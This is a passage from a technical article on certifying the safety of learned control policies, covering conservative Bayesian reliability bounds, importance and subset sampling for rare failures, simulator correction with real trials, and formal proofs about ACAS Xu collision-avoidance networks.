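Developers may also point to steady improvement from one version to the next. Zhao and colleagues reject this as a basis for safety decisions, because some updates make a system worse even when the general trend is upwards. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until the next failure occurred, so it is least informative about the latest version, which is the one the certifier cares about.

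### Doubts about independence

The formula assumes that each test demand gives the assessor new information, which may be untrue if the checking program is faulty or the demands are all easy. Salako and Zhao account for this possibility with an extra parameter for the chance that one failure follows another. At the extreme, the first result determines all the others, so *n* clean results provide no more evidence than one.

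Let *κ* be the assessor's probability that the results cluster. If *κ* is no more than 1 − *θ*, and the assessor sees no reason to expect successes and failures to alternate, the least favourable prior gives

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\kappa)(1-p)^n + \kappa(1-p)}$$

The last term in the denominator does not shrink as *n* grows. With *θ* at 90% and *κ* at 1%, the reactor policy needs about 10,100 clean demands instead of 8,300. Confidence peaks at 98% after about 45,000 clean demands, then falls to 82% at 300,000 and less than 1% at a million. With *κ* at 5%, confidence never reaches 95%.

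More successes can reduce confidence because the assessor has vouched only for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A policy with that rate would probably fail on about ten demands in a million, so a million demands without a failure fit better with a fault in the tests. Confidence does not decline this way if the assessor has grounds for believing that the software might contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider that belief reasonable for simple nuclear protection systems, but not for driving software that relies on machine learning.

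A few isolated misses can eventually help because they rule out the extreme form of clustering, but they also greatly increase the number of tests required.

In one example from Salako and Zhao, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor has even a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to 1 in 10. Few assessors could honestly claim to have less doubt than that about their test equipment, so for long test runs, checking the equipment may be more useful than running more tests.

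### Credit for an earlier version

Suppose version 3 of the policy has passed its 8,300 demands, and the engineers then retrain it to produce version 4. The classical test of version 4 does not use the old results, but the assessor may assign probability *φ* to version 4 being no worse than version 3.

Zhao and colleagues derive the confidence this belief supports. With *n_A* clean demands for the old version and *n_B* for the new, and assuming that the old version might be almost perfect, it is

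$$C = \frac{M(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{M(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

where *M* = *φ* + *θ* − 1. The last term in the denominator covers the case in which the old version was excellent and retraining spoiled it. Old successes cannot count against that possibility. If *M* is zero or less, the method supports no confidence at all.

With *θ* still at 90%, an assessor who is certain that version 4 is no worse needs no new tests. One who is 99% sure needs about 2,400 clean demands. One who is 90% sure needs about 14,600, well above the 8,300 that version 3 needed with no earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for cars. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new one needed about 19 million at a *φ* of 99%, but about 170 million at 80%.

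The strong belief *θ* applies only to version 3. For version 4, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than version 3. If the engineers repeated for version 4 all the checks that justified *θ* for version 3, the assessor could apply *θ* to version 4 directly and ask for 8,300 demands. Without those checks, the assessor needs the larger number.

### Reusing evidence when conditions change

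A car can also meet new conditions without any change to its software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose a way to carry evidence from one season to another in the same city. They argue against both reusing all the old evidence, which can produce false confidence, and discarding it all, which wastes costly data.

In their example, 14% of the driving situations the car meets in winter are difficult, compared with 9% in summer. This supports 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 situation in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer.

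Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 clean summer situations give 84.4% confidence without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter situations. They estimate that those winter situations replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving raises confidence by less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter results apply to summer.

The exchange rate of about eight to one is plausible, but an assessor should not use it yet. With the same beliefs and tests but no winter evidence, the basic formula gives 82.7%, not 84.4%, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem. A lower share of difficult situations also doesn't guarantee fewer failures. If glare from a low summer sun disrupted the car's perception more than rain did, summer could be more dangerous despite having fewer situations that experts would call difficult.

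### Objections to the method

The least favourable prior allows only two failure rates, *ε* and a value just above *p*. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, argue that this prior serves to show the worst conclusion allowed by the constraints the assessor has stated. The assessor believes only those constraints, so it doesn't matter that no engineer believes the failure rate must be one of two values.

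The method can also seem too cautious. Salako and Muhammad compare a flat prior with a conservative analysis that keeps only the probability the prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between there and 1 in 10,000, and above that. To be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, the flat prior requires 4,602 clean demands and the conservative analysis 46,861. In some cases, a single failure leaves the conservative answer at zero however many successes follow. They regard this as a sign that the assessor's evidence is too weak to rule out a bad system. That is fair, and the assessor can respond by finding grounds for a more detailed belief, but this does little to help a company that has a good policy and cannot afford ten times as many tests.

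The word "conservative" can also mislead, because the least favourable prior for one question may be too favourable for another. Each new question therefore needs its own calculation. For the reactor policy with *θ* at 50%, after 32,700 clean demands, the prior used for the 95% claim gives an expected miss rate of 1.45 in 100,000, while another prior that fits the same beliefs gives 1.85. A company that used the lower figure to calculate expected injuries would understate the worst case by more than a fifth.

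The most serious objection is that *θ* may be just a guess. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that nobody has settled how best to derive such beliefs from varied evidence, and they suggest using ranges instead of single values. For the reactor, if experts put *θ* between 70% and 90%, the assessor can simply use 70% and ask for 23,300 demands.

The assessor can also work backwards to find how much prior confidence the company needs. After 20,000 clean demands, someone can be 95% confident in the claim only if they were already at least 76% confident that the policy misses no more than 1 in 100,000. The company then has to defend that 76% with evidence from outside the tests. If it can't, it can run the remaining 9,956 demands and rely on the classical bound.

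## Estimating rare failures by simulation

If the simulator is accurate, a long enough run of simulated demands without a failure can show that the policy meets its failure-rate limit. It doesn't show whether the true rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million, which matters if the company wants to compare two good policies or support a stricter claim. Engineers have to see failures to estimate the rate, and a good policy produces very few.

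### The cost of plain simulation

Suppose engineers draw *n* demands in the proportions in which they occur in service and count the misses. The typical error, relative to the true rate *p*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since *np* is the expected number of misses, estimating the miss rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 misses. If the miss rate is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. At one minute per run, one computer would need 190 years.

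### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by simulating dangerous demands more often than they occur and counting each one for less. EUROCONTROL did something similar when it gave most of its artificial encounters to one subgroup and then scaled the results back. The general procedure is:

1. Write down *q*(*s*), the share of demands in service that are of kind *s*.
2. Choose an altered distribution *g*(*s*) under which misses are common.
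3. Draw *n* demands from *g*, simulate each, and record *m* = 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.
4. Give each run the weight *w*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)/*g*(*s*) and average the results:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(s_i)}{g(s_i)}\,m(s_i)$$

The same weighting failed on the logs of the 90 °C rule because they lacked overlap. Here the engineers choose *g* themselves, and the estimate is correct on average as long as *g* gives a nonzero probability to every demand the policy can miss.

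Suppose the policy misses demands only when the coolant pump fails at full load during a heatwave. These make up 1 in 100,000 demands, and the policy misses a tenth of them, so its failure rate is one in a million. If the engineers simulate only such demands, each run has a weight of 1 in 100,000 and 10% of the runs are misses. The variance of a single weighted result is

$$0.1 \times (10^{-5})^2 - (10^{-6})^2 = 9 \times 10^{-12}$$

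which is nine times the square of the failure rate. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 9/0.1² = 900 runs, or 15 hours instead of 190 years. But the engineers could only choose this *g* because they knew where the policy fails.

### A failure mode the sampler never visits

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when engineers know about only one of two failure modes. In a reactor version of the paper's example, the flow meter's error follows a normal distribution, and the policy misses a demand if the meter reads at least 4.75 standard deviations too high or too low. Each of these two failures happens about once in a million demands, so the true failure rate is about two in a million.

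The engineers know that high readings cause misses, but not that low readings do too. They shift the curve so that its centre lies at the upper threshold, and about half of their runs are misses. After 10,000 runs they estimate the rate at one in a million, with a calculated error of about 2%. The true rate is twice as high, because low readings cause as many misses as high ones. Under the shifted curve, a reading below the lower threshold has a chance of about 1 in 10²¹, so the runs will almost certainly not include one.

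The estimate is still right on average, but only because one of those unseen runs would have a weight of about 10¹⁵. The error can also be much larger than a factor of two. If the policy failed at 4 standard deviations on the low side, the engineers would report the same figure, but the true rate would be 32 times higher.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes how a poorly chosen sampling distribution *g* and too few runs generally lead engineers either to see no failures or to estimate the probability of only some of the possible failures.

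### Checks on the weights

The 2% error is calculated from the spread of the results, so it cannot reflect a failure that never appeared. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. The estimated variance is likely to fall below any chosen tolerance within a number of runs that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is.

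Other checks use the weights. One is the effective sample size, introduced earlier for service logs, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) calls a classic diagnostic. Another fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate *k*, which describes how heavy their tail is. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) gives 0.7 as the practical upper limit for *k*. The weights should also average 1 across all runs, including those that are not misses. In the flow meter example, the average would usually be well below 1, a sign that the engineers had barely sampled ordinary conditions. It would be just as low if there were no second failure mode.

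*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) presents such a check's reliance on only the observed weights as an advantage. This also limits its use to a certifier, because the weights can look acceptable even when the runs include no failures of one kind. Suppose the engineers draw half of their 10,000 runs from ordinary demands and half from the shifted curve. No weight can then exceed 2, and the estimate would normally pass all these checks. But the chance of seeing even one low-side miss is still only 0.5%, so the estimate would almost certainly be half the true rate.

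The engineers can find the second mode by shifting the curve in the other direction or by widening it. If they make the meter's errors 4.75 times as large, about 16% of runs fall beyond each threshold. Widening works well for one uncertain quantity but much less well for a hundred. A certifier can ask for estimates from several quite different choices of *g*, and should be worried if the estimates disagree.

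Arief and colleagues propose a more systematic remedy. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, then sample around each of the most likely points inside it. The result overstates the failure rate if the boundary is too wide. The boundary is guaranteed to enclose every failure only if any demand more extreme than a failure is also a failure. A learned policy may break this condition, since it could recognise very fast heating and shut down in time but misjudge moderately fast heating.

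### A bound that allows for unseen failures

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound for the mixed kind of sampling. If a share *λ* of the runs comes from the altered distribution and the rest from ordinary demands, no weight exceeds *W* = 1/(1 − *λ*). With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most

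$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln 40}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln 40}{3(n-1)}$$

where *V̂* is the sample variance of the weighted results. The method first searches for the region where failures seem likely and then samples that region more heavily.

The method was tested on a simulated drone that had to stay within a height band. With a million runs, 15% of them using altered sampling, it bounded the failure rate at 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation and a true rate of about 1.37%. The search had missed some of the failures, but the bound covers those too, because the other 85% of the runs used ordinary sampling.

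A failure rate above 1% isn't rare. For the reactor, the method would do worse than ordinary testing. With half the runs altered, the last term alone stays above 1 in 10,000 until about 172,000 runs, whereas ordinary testing needs 29,956 runs without a miss. Any method that makes no assumption about where failures lie faces a similar limit, because the policy might fail in a region that the altered distribution never reaches, and only the ordinary runs provide evidence about that. To certify a very low rate with fewer runs, the company has to argue that it knows where all the important failures are.

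### Reaching failures in stages

Subset simulation doesn't require the engineers to know in advance where the policy fails. It does need a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the peak temperature *T* of the batch. The engineers simulate ordinary demands and find the temperature that the hottest tenth exceed. They make small random changes to those runs and keep the changed versions that still exceed it. (A further random acceptance step keeps the mix of demands realistic.) They then find the temperature that the hottest tenth of the new runs exceed, and repeat until they reach 115 °C:

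$$p = P(T>T_1)\times P(T>T_2\mid T>T_1)\times\cdots\times P(T>115\mid T>T_{K-1})$$

Six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a failure rate of one in a million. If the runs were independent, about 5,400 per stage, or 32,000 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. In practice it takes more, because runs made by changing earlier ones resemble them.

The method can also miss a failure mode if the batches that lead to it look cool at the first stage, because the engineers then discard them. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that the practical version is efficient, and they warn that it can underestimate the failure rate with no sign that the estimate is wrong.

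Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard cut-offs with a gradual shift towards failure. Let *f*(*s*) be a safety score, with failure at or below *γ*. At stage *k*, they sample demands in proportion to

$$q(s)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k\max(0,\,f(s)-\gamma)\big)$$

When *β* is zero, the demands are ordinary, and as *β* rises, safe runs become less likely. The method uses the slope of the safety score to move towards failures. It estimates the ratio between neighbouring stages from their overlap (the "bridge"), and a neural network transforms the samples to increase that overlap.

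### Racing policies and rocket landings

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator queries, 50,000 to 100,000, and repeated each estimate ten times. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true rate, calculated from their published mean-square errors. The subset simulation column is for a variant called adaptive multilevel splitting.

| System | Failures per 100,000 | Plain simulation | Subset simulation | Neural bridge |
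|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network driving a car up a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy A | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing policies use neural networks to drive from images. Their average scores over two million tracks were almost the same, 903 and 899, but policy A's score fell to 150 or below more than twice as often. A certifier who looked only at the averages would have missed this difference. Policy A also failed in two distinct ways, while policy B failed in one.

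The rockets, whose controllers were not learned, had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusts described by 100 numbers. The hill-climbing network came with a formal proof that covered only starts from rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the network sometimes failed. Subset simulation did worse than plain simulation in this test because the failures lay in a very irregular region.

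Ten repetitions give only a rough comparison. For the hill-climbing network, 100,000 plain runs should have a typical error of about 79%, so the observed 49% was probably low by chance. With errors of 48% and 35%, a single estimate of each racing policy can't reliably show which is safer.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Some methods only look for failures. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to ACAS X, trains a second program to disturb the system, for example by adding sensor noise. The program earns a large reward for causing a failure and loses points for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to search for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure.

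Engineers can use a sequence that a search finds to make the policy fail to repair the policy, but they can't infer the failure rate from it. Thousands of other such sequences may exist, and 500 failures found by a search could all be versions of an event that happens once in a billion demands. A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the rate either, because nobody knows how likely it was to find one that existed. Sinha and colleagues point out that showing some failure exists is trivial for a car in city traffic, so what matters is how often failures happen.

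The two kinds of method work well together. The company can search first, design *g* to cover every failure it finds, and then estimate the rate with fresh runs.

### Guarantees from simulated rollouts

A rollout is one complete run of a policy. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat the simulator as a random number generator and each rollout as one draw. This gives the same binomial bound on the failure rate as ordinary testing. The bound holds however complicated the policy or simulator is.

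Simulations can also bound how bad nearly all rollouts will be. If the company simulates 29,956 demands, it can be 95% confident that at most 1 demand in 10,000 would reach a higher temperature than the hottest simulated one. If that one peaked at 104 °C, the company could conclude with the same confidence that nearly all batches stay at least 11 degrees below the danger point, which it could not learn by counting misses. A bound on the average loss also requires a known limit on the largest possible loss, because otherwise a very rare and very large loss could change the average.

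These guarantees assume that the simulator is exact and the rollouts are independent, though Vincent and his co-authors acknowledge that neither is ever quite true. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most a known gap, the company can add the gap to the bound. With a gap of 5 in 100,000, it would need about 59,900 runs without a failure to meet its limit, and with a gap of 1 in 10,000, no number of runs would be enough.

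Vincent and colleagues allowed for gaps of up to 15 percentage points in experiments with a simulated walking robot. The bound held at its stated confidence whenever the true gap was within the allowance. They don't say how to find the gap for a particular system. The company would need tens of thousands of real demands to show directly that the gap is below 5 in 100,000, and with those it could bound the failure rate without a simulator.

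In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) calculate upper and lower bounds on how often a learned policy breaks a safety rule. They then generate situations from the region where the policy's safety is uncertain and train it further on them. They assume that the sampled runs represent those in deployment and call this assumption "trivial", but a certifier would probably find it the hardest part of the argument to accept.

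### The simulator's own error

Small mistakes in a simulator affect estimates of rare events much more than estimates of averages. In the flow meter example, suppose the meter's real errors are 10% larger than the engineers assumed. The average reading stays the same, but the threshold is only 4.3 standard deviations away, and the failure rate is nearly eight times higher.

As with the aircraft encounter model, engineers can vary the assumed frequencies *q*(*s*) to see how much such mistakes matter. If they have stored the runs and their weights, they can do this without rerunning the simulator. Varying the frequencies doesn't help if wrong physics makes the simulator record a miss as a catch.

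The company can measure errors in the simulator's physics in degrees instead of as a probability. If simulated and real peak temperatures differ by less than 2 degrees in several hundred ordinary batches, the engineers could count every simulated batch that passes 113 °C as a miss. That comparison is feasible, but the company still has to argue that the simulator is as accurate in a near-runaway as in an ordinary batch.

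DNV, which employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, lists the assumptions behind such certificates in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The test setup must reflect the real system well enough, the assumed mix of operating conditions must be right, and the statistical conditions must hold. DNV argues that conditional evidence is still valuable if others can examine and challenge the assumptions. This is reasonable only if the certificate states them next to the number.

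### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. They simulate *n* + *N* situations, choose *n* of them at random, and run those on the real robot as well. If *Y* is the real result and *F* the simulated one, the corrected average is

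$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}F_i$$

The first term is the simulator's average error. If the robot scores 80% in simulation, and real scores average 5 points lower than simulated ones in the paired trials, the corrected score is 75%. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but it is narrower than an interval from the real trials alone only if the simulator predicts the results of those trials well.

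Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They gave it other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Without simulation, they would have needed over 25% more real trials to get the same precision.

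For a second policy, the saving was about 20%, with a correlation of 0.59 between simulated and real scores. When the hardest starting position was left out, real scores varied less, which left the simulator less to predict. The correlation dropped to about zero, and simulation no longer helped. A controller good enough to certify is likely to cause the same problem, because nearly all of its real trials will succeed.

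Extra simulation can't remove the uncertainty in the first term. Even if the simulator agrees with the real system in all 60 paired trials, it could still miss up to 5% of cases in which the real system fails. The company would need about 30,000 real demands to bring that figure down to 1 in 10,000.

Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work could choose real trials where simulation and reality differ most. The reactor company could start with the inhibitor, since every simulated shutdown depends on how fast it works. At 80 °C, the company can flood a vessel with inhibitor and measure the delay before it takes effect without risking a runaway. At 95 °C, where the learned policy waits longest, the same test needs a batch that will certainly cool by itself if the inhibitor fails.

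## Proving part of the controller's behaviour

A proof covers every situation in its region, including those that fall between the ones engineers tested or simulated. How useful the proof is to a certifier depends on what the engineers proved.

### One decision or a whole encounter

The most studied example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Every second, it advises a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), a strong one (3 degrees a second), or no turn. Its decision tables need over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling about 3 MB, to imitate an early version of the tables. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

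In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks with a program called Reluplex, which searches for an input that breaks a stated property and can show that none exists. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) cites one of these properties, that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft (the intruder) is straight ahead and approaching.

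A property like this concerns a single decision. It leaves out how the drone moves during the turn and what the network advises a second later. For the reactor, engineers might prove that the policy orders a shutdown at every reading above 95 °C. That would be useful, but a batch warming at 5 °C a minute can no longer be saved once it reaches 95 °C. To prove that the vessel is safe, the engineers also need a model of how batches warm.

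### Following encounters forwards

A closed-loop proof shows that no permitted starting point leads to an accident, however many decisions follow. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, produced such proofs for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Their method, reachability analysis, works as follows:

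1. Divide the possible situations into small cells, and mark those in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verification program to list all the advice the network might give anywhere inside it.
3. Calculate every situation that could follow a second later, given limits on how the aircraft move, and mark the cells that contain those situations.
4. Repeat. If a near-collision cell becomes marked, the proof fails. If the marked set stops changing without including one, no near collision can ever happen in the model.

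The calculation uses the conservative assumption that any advice possible in one part of a cell is possible in all of it. A successful proof is therefore sound, but a proof may fail only because the cells were too large.

VerticalCAS uses nine networks that take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for its table. The networks give the same advice as the table only 94.9% of the time, but the proof doesn't depend on this agreement because it checks whether the aircraft stay apart. With pilots accelerating exactly as expected, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they met horizontally. A near collision means a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. When accelerations varied by up to 5 feet per second squared, the proof still guaranteed a separation of 101 feet, but it failed when they varied by up to 6.

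HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. The analysis took 227 hours of processor time and guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, where less than 500 feet counts as a near collision. It assumed that the two aircraft flew at exactly 200 and 185 feet per second, and the proof failed if their turn rates varied even slightly. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily, the proof held when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees a second. It failed when the aircraft flew at the same speed or when position errors reached 5%.

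These assumptions are narrow because a proof must hold for every manoeuvre the model allows. Even a one-in-a-billion manoeuvre makes the proof fail if it causes a near collision, so engineers have to exclude extreme behaviour from the model. The VerticalCAS proof assumed an intruder in level flight, although the designers had computed the original table for intruders that accelerate up and down.

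Failed proofs can still be informative. The proof for VerticalCAS failed when pilots could respond three seconds late. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the previous instruction, which could lead to a near collision. With a rule that prevented a second reversal, the proof succeeded again.

### Barrier certificates

The barrier certificates mentioned earlier replace the step-by-step calculation with a single function *B* of the system's state. In symbols, engineers have to prove three statements about it:

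$$B(x)\le 0 \ \text{ at every permitted start}$$

$$B(x)>0 \ \text{ in every unsafe state}$$

$$B(x)\le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ B(x')\le 0$$

Here *x*′ is any state that can follow *x* one step later under the policy.

For the reactor, let *T* be the temperature and *r* its rate of rise in degrees per minute. Suppose the policy reads exact values every second, *r* never exceeds 6, and *r* grows by at most 0.2 in any minute. During the five minutes that the inhibitor takes to work, the batch can then warm by at most 5*r* + 2.5 degrees. A shutdown order is in time if *T* + 5*r* is no more than 112.5, which suggests the function

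$$B(T,r) = T + 5r - 112.5$$

A batch counts as unsafe if it is still running when *B* is above zero. Batches start cold and warm slowly, so *B* is negative at the start. In one second, *T* + 5*r* can rise by at most 0.12, so it can't jump over the band from 110 to 112.5. If the policy orders a shutdown everywhere in that band, *B* never rises above zero in a running batch.

The engineers now only have to prove a property of a single decision, which a program like Reluplex can check. The barrier function and the model of the vessel connect that decision to what happens over time.

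The proof does not cover events that the model excludes, such as a sudden pump failure. If the coolant pump suddenly stops at 100 °C and *r* jumps from 1 to 4, *T* + 5*r* jumps from 105 to 120, and a shutdown may already be too late, even though the policy has made no mistake and the proof is still correct for the model. Small sensor errors are easier to accommodate, since an error of 1 degree in *T* and 0.2 in *r* would use up 2 of the 2.4 degrees to spare.

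Finding a barrier function is usually much harder than this. Engineers may choose a general formula and let an optimiser set its coefficients, or train a second network to act as *B* and then verify it. If they find none, the system may still be safe.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks were safe at all the speeds they were trained for. They assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors are perfect, that the drone follows advice instantly and exactly, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

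They started with every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, and divided these into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They rounded those positions, headings and speeds to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points, and kept only the points where the advice would lead to the near collision. They then repeated this from the remaining points, going back one second at a time. If no points remain, no path leads to that set. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin, it has found a complete path to a near collision.

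Such a path is certain to exist only for networks with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks from the same starting point. If the aircraft stayed apart, they made the grid finer and searched again. The method only requires running the networks, not analysing their internals, so it works for networks of any size or type.

The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on it too. In one case, a drone flying at 114 feet per second had already cleared the path of a much faster intruder coming from behind. If the drone had flown straight, the intruder would have missed it by over 4,000 feet. Instead, the networks advised right turns for almost a minute, which brought the drone within 254 feet of the intruder.

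In three of the four failures that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the intruder flew at 1,100 feet per second or more. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the ACAS Xu standard's speed limit as 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second, so these three fall outside it. In the fourth, the drone flew at 111 feet per second and the intruder at 390, both well within the limit. A few seconds before the near collision, the intruder crossed directly behind the drone, so the angle fed to the network jumped from −180 to 180 degrees and the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

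The networks can satisfy every property that Katz and colleagues proved and still steer a drone into an intruder, because each property concerns only a single decision and the proofs cover only the properties that someone thought to check.

The favourable assumptions make the failures more convincing, since the networks had no sensor noise or slow pilot to blame. They make a successful proof less convincing for the same reason. Bak and Tran did prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but nearly all of that range is above the standard's limit. The proof also applies only to networks with rounded inputs and checks for near collisions once a second. (A manufacturer could install the rounding in the aircraft, probably at a small cost in performance.)

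They also ran the search at the two speeds used for HorizontalCAS and proved in about a minute that the rounded system was safe. A proof at one pair of speeds can therefore succeed for networks that fail at others, so the HorizontalCAS result may not hold at other speeds.

Simulation would have found some of these failures. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran averaged 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when one was climbing or descending towards the other. The fastest drone in any simulated failure flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found failures at up to 964. Like any search for failures, though, the backward search can't give a failure rate.

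### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues compare a network's advice with the original table at every grid point and store a correction wherever the two differ, so they don't need to prove anything about the network's internals. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and uses the network's advice only if no correction is stored there. They call the network and its corrections together a Safety Net, and they built one for each of the two simplified systems, here called HCAS and VCAS.

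| Measure | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues note that a current flight computer has 512 MB, and they compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table needs for ACAS X, a much larger system. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million. Since a Safety Net returns only the chosen advice, a plain table with one byte per grid point could store the same advice in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so the networks save no space for these two systems. Better storage of the corrections would reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB, but a plain table could also be packed more tightly. Safety Nets may be more useful for the full ACAS X tables,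 which have far more entries, but nobody has yet built one at that scale.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points, so it is narrower than "100% correct" suggests. In HCAS, neighbouring bearings are 9 degrees apart. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every point reduces the generalisation gap EASA asks about to zero, but this is true only at those points. An earlier version from 2021 proved agreement over continuous regions, but only at fixed speeds and with both aircraft at the same altitude.

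A Safety Net that agrees with the table can still be unsafe, because it will repeat any advice in the table that leads to a collision. A certifier would therefore also need evidence about the closed loop. Bak and Tran's backward search should suit a Safety Net well, because it already rounds its inputs.

### Testing only what the proof leaves out

A proof that covers most demands can still greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose engineers prove that the policy catches every demand except those in a remainder, which makes up a share *w* of all demands. If the policy misses a share *p_R* of the demands in the remainder, its total failure rate is

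$$p = w\,p_R$$

For the reactor, let *w* be 0.1%. The policy then meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 if it misses no more than 1 in 10 demands in the remainder. A policy that missed more than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 29 tests, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. So if 29 tests are drawn from the remainder in the proportions that occur in service, passing all of them supports the company's claim at 95% confidence.

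| Share of demands outside the proof | Tests needed, no misses |
|---|---|
| 100% (no proof) | 29,956 |
| 10% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.01% | 0 |

The last row needs no tests because the company would meet its target even if the policy missed every demand in the remainder. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies the same calculation to a limit of one failure in a billion. A remainder of one in a thousand reduces the number of tests needed from 3 billion to 3 million.

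They also wrote a tool that divides a program's inputs into regions, proves what it can and samples the rest. In one experiment it took about 520 samples to determine whether a failure rate met a threshold, in cases where 200,000 plain samples had not been enough. The tool handles ordinary programs that use whole-number arithmetic, not neural networks. The formula, however, doesn't depend on how engineers obtained the proof.

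Twenty-nine demands may be few enough to stage with real equipment, which would remove the simulator's errors from this part of the argument. But the test is hard to pass. The remainder probably contains the hardest demands, and a policy that misses 1 in 20 of the demands in the remainder, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 23% chance of passing.

### Finding out how large the remainder is

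The calculation works only if the company knows *w*, which verification programs don't measure. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues ran a forward analysis of the ACAS Xu networks at one pair of speeds. They proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations after about 12 days of computing.

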